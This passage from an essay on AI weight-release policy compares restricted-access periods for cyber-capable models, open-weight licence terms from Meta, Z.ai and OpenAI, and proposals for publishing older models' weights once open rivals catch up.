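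| Restricted period | Time a rival needs | Defenders' time if the rival works independently | Defenders' time if the rival has to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 2 months | 3 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 2 months | 8 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 2 weeks | 5 months | 5 months | 5.5 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 5 months | 11 months |

In the last row, an independent rival publishes its model a month before the closed developer starts selling. During that month, the restriction keeps paying customers waiting while attackers already have an equivalent model.

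Anthropic restricted Mythos for about two months, and Kimi's weights came out five months after the restriction ended. The total of seven months fits the first row if Moonshot had to copy, but it fits equally well if Moonshot worked independently and needed seven months. The dates alone therefore cannot show whether Anthropic's restriction delayed anyone.

The table also assumes that the safeguards hold once the model is on sale. If attackers bypass them on the first day, defenders have the capability to themselves only for the restricted period, which was two months for Mythos.

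An extra two months may not achieve much. At the rate that open-source maintainers were fixing the flaws Anthropic reported, two months would bring about 200 more fixes, against a backlog of more than 4,000. Those fixes would then have to reach users. Epoch AI researchers reported that when they gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, the model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A fix therefore counts as preparation only if users have installed it by the time an attacker gets the model.

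### Between a closed licence and full release

Some developers have looked for terms that let the public have the weights while the developer keeps some control or income. The best known is Meta's Llama licence, which from 2023 let almost anyone use and modify the models for free but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. This stopped Meta's largest competitors from using Llama freely. Meta also collected a share of revenue from some of the cloud companies that hosted it. The threshold applied to a company's user count on the day Meta released each version, so a company that grew past 700 million later did not need permission for that version.

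Meta's Llama licence controlled honest companies much better than anyone else. It banned military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised. It could not switch the model off, and suing a foreign army's researchers would have been pointless.

Z.ai waited until after a trial with security partners to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, releasing them on August 25, 2026, 11 days after the launch. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic.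 The delay gave Z.ai time to finish its tests but gave defenders very little, since Anthropic said maintainers needed two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw.

The licence that came with the weights permits nearly everything. The one exception, according to noze, is that a company whose group has revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. The licence does not mention a fee, but Z.ai decides what the review covers, which gives it bargaining power over the largest cloud companies. The licence exempts products with the model built into particular features and companies that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere. A large cloud company could probably avoid the review by sending its customers' requests to a smaller host.

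As a security measure, the review targets the wrong companies, because large hosts have the staff to monitor their customers and a reputation to lose. An attacker can use a small host or run the model privately, without a review in either case. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, without the review requirement, and by September 2 people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model.

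The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft put the condition on the developer instead, allowing OpenAI to publish open-weight models that "meet requisite capability criteria", which OpenAI did not explain. The criteria were probably an upper limit, since Microsoft was paying for an exclusive licence and would not have wanted OpenAI to give away its best work. OpenAI's open models were already less capable than its paid ones. The AI Frontiers commentary noted that OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the frontier, and released GPT-5 two days later. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss scored about nine points lower than GPT-5, slightly more than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

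A limit like this protects sales of the paid models while still attracting programmers to OpenAI's tools. It restricts only what OpenAI publishes, so others can train a released model further until it no longer meets the criteria. Z.ai, for example, more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation scores in GLM-5.3 without changing the base model. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence in April 2026, which removed the most obvious reason for the limit. OpenAI and Microsoft have not said whether the criteria still apply.

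The simplest compromise is to publish a model once it is old. Musk's xAI did this in August 2025 with a version of Grok 2, about a year after the model's launch. The developer can earn money from the model while it is still competitive, and keeps full control until it publishes. Open models are three to six months behind closed ones on general tests, so publishing a year-old model is unlikely to add much danger. The model is also unlikely to be anyone's first choice, though researchers would value studying one that millions of people had used.

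Users can evade the delay only by stealing or copying the model, but the developer can break its promise. Some software companies solve this with a licence that becomes open source on a fixed date. An AI company could do something similar by giving customers the weights under such a licence from the start, but that would commit the company to the date even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

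A safer rule would be to publish an old model's weights once the best open model matches it in the abilities that worry the developer. For hacking, that would have meant holding Mythos 5's weights until at least November 2026. The developer would have to retrain the old model with current methods before testing it, because an attacker would retrain it too. It would also have to consider how much the weights reveal about the models it still sells, which may be why so few companies publish their old models.
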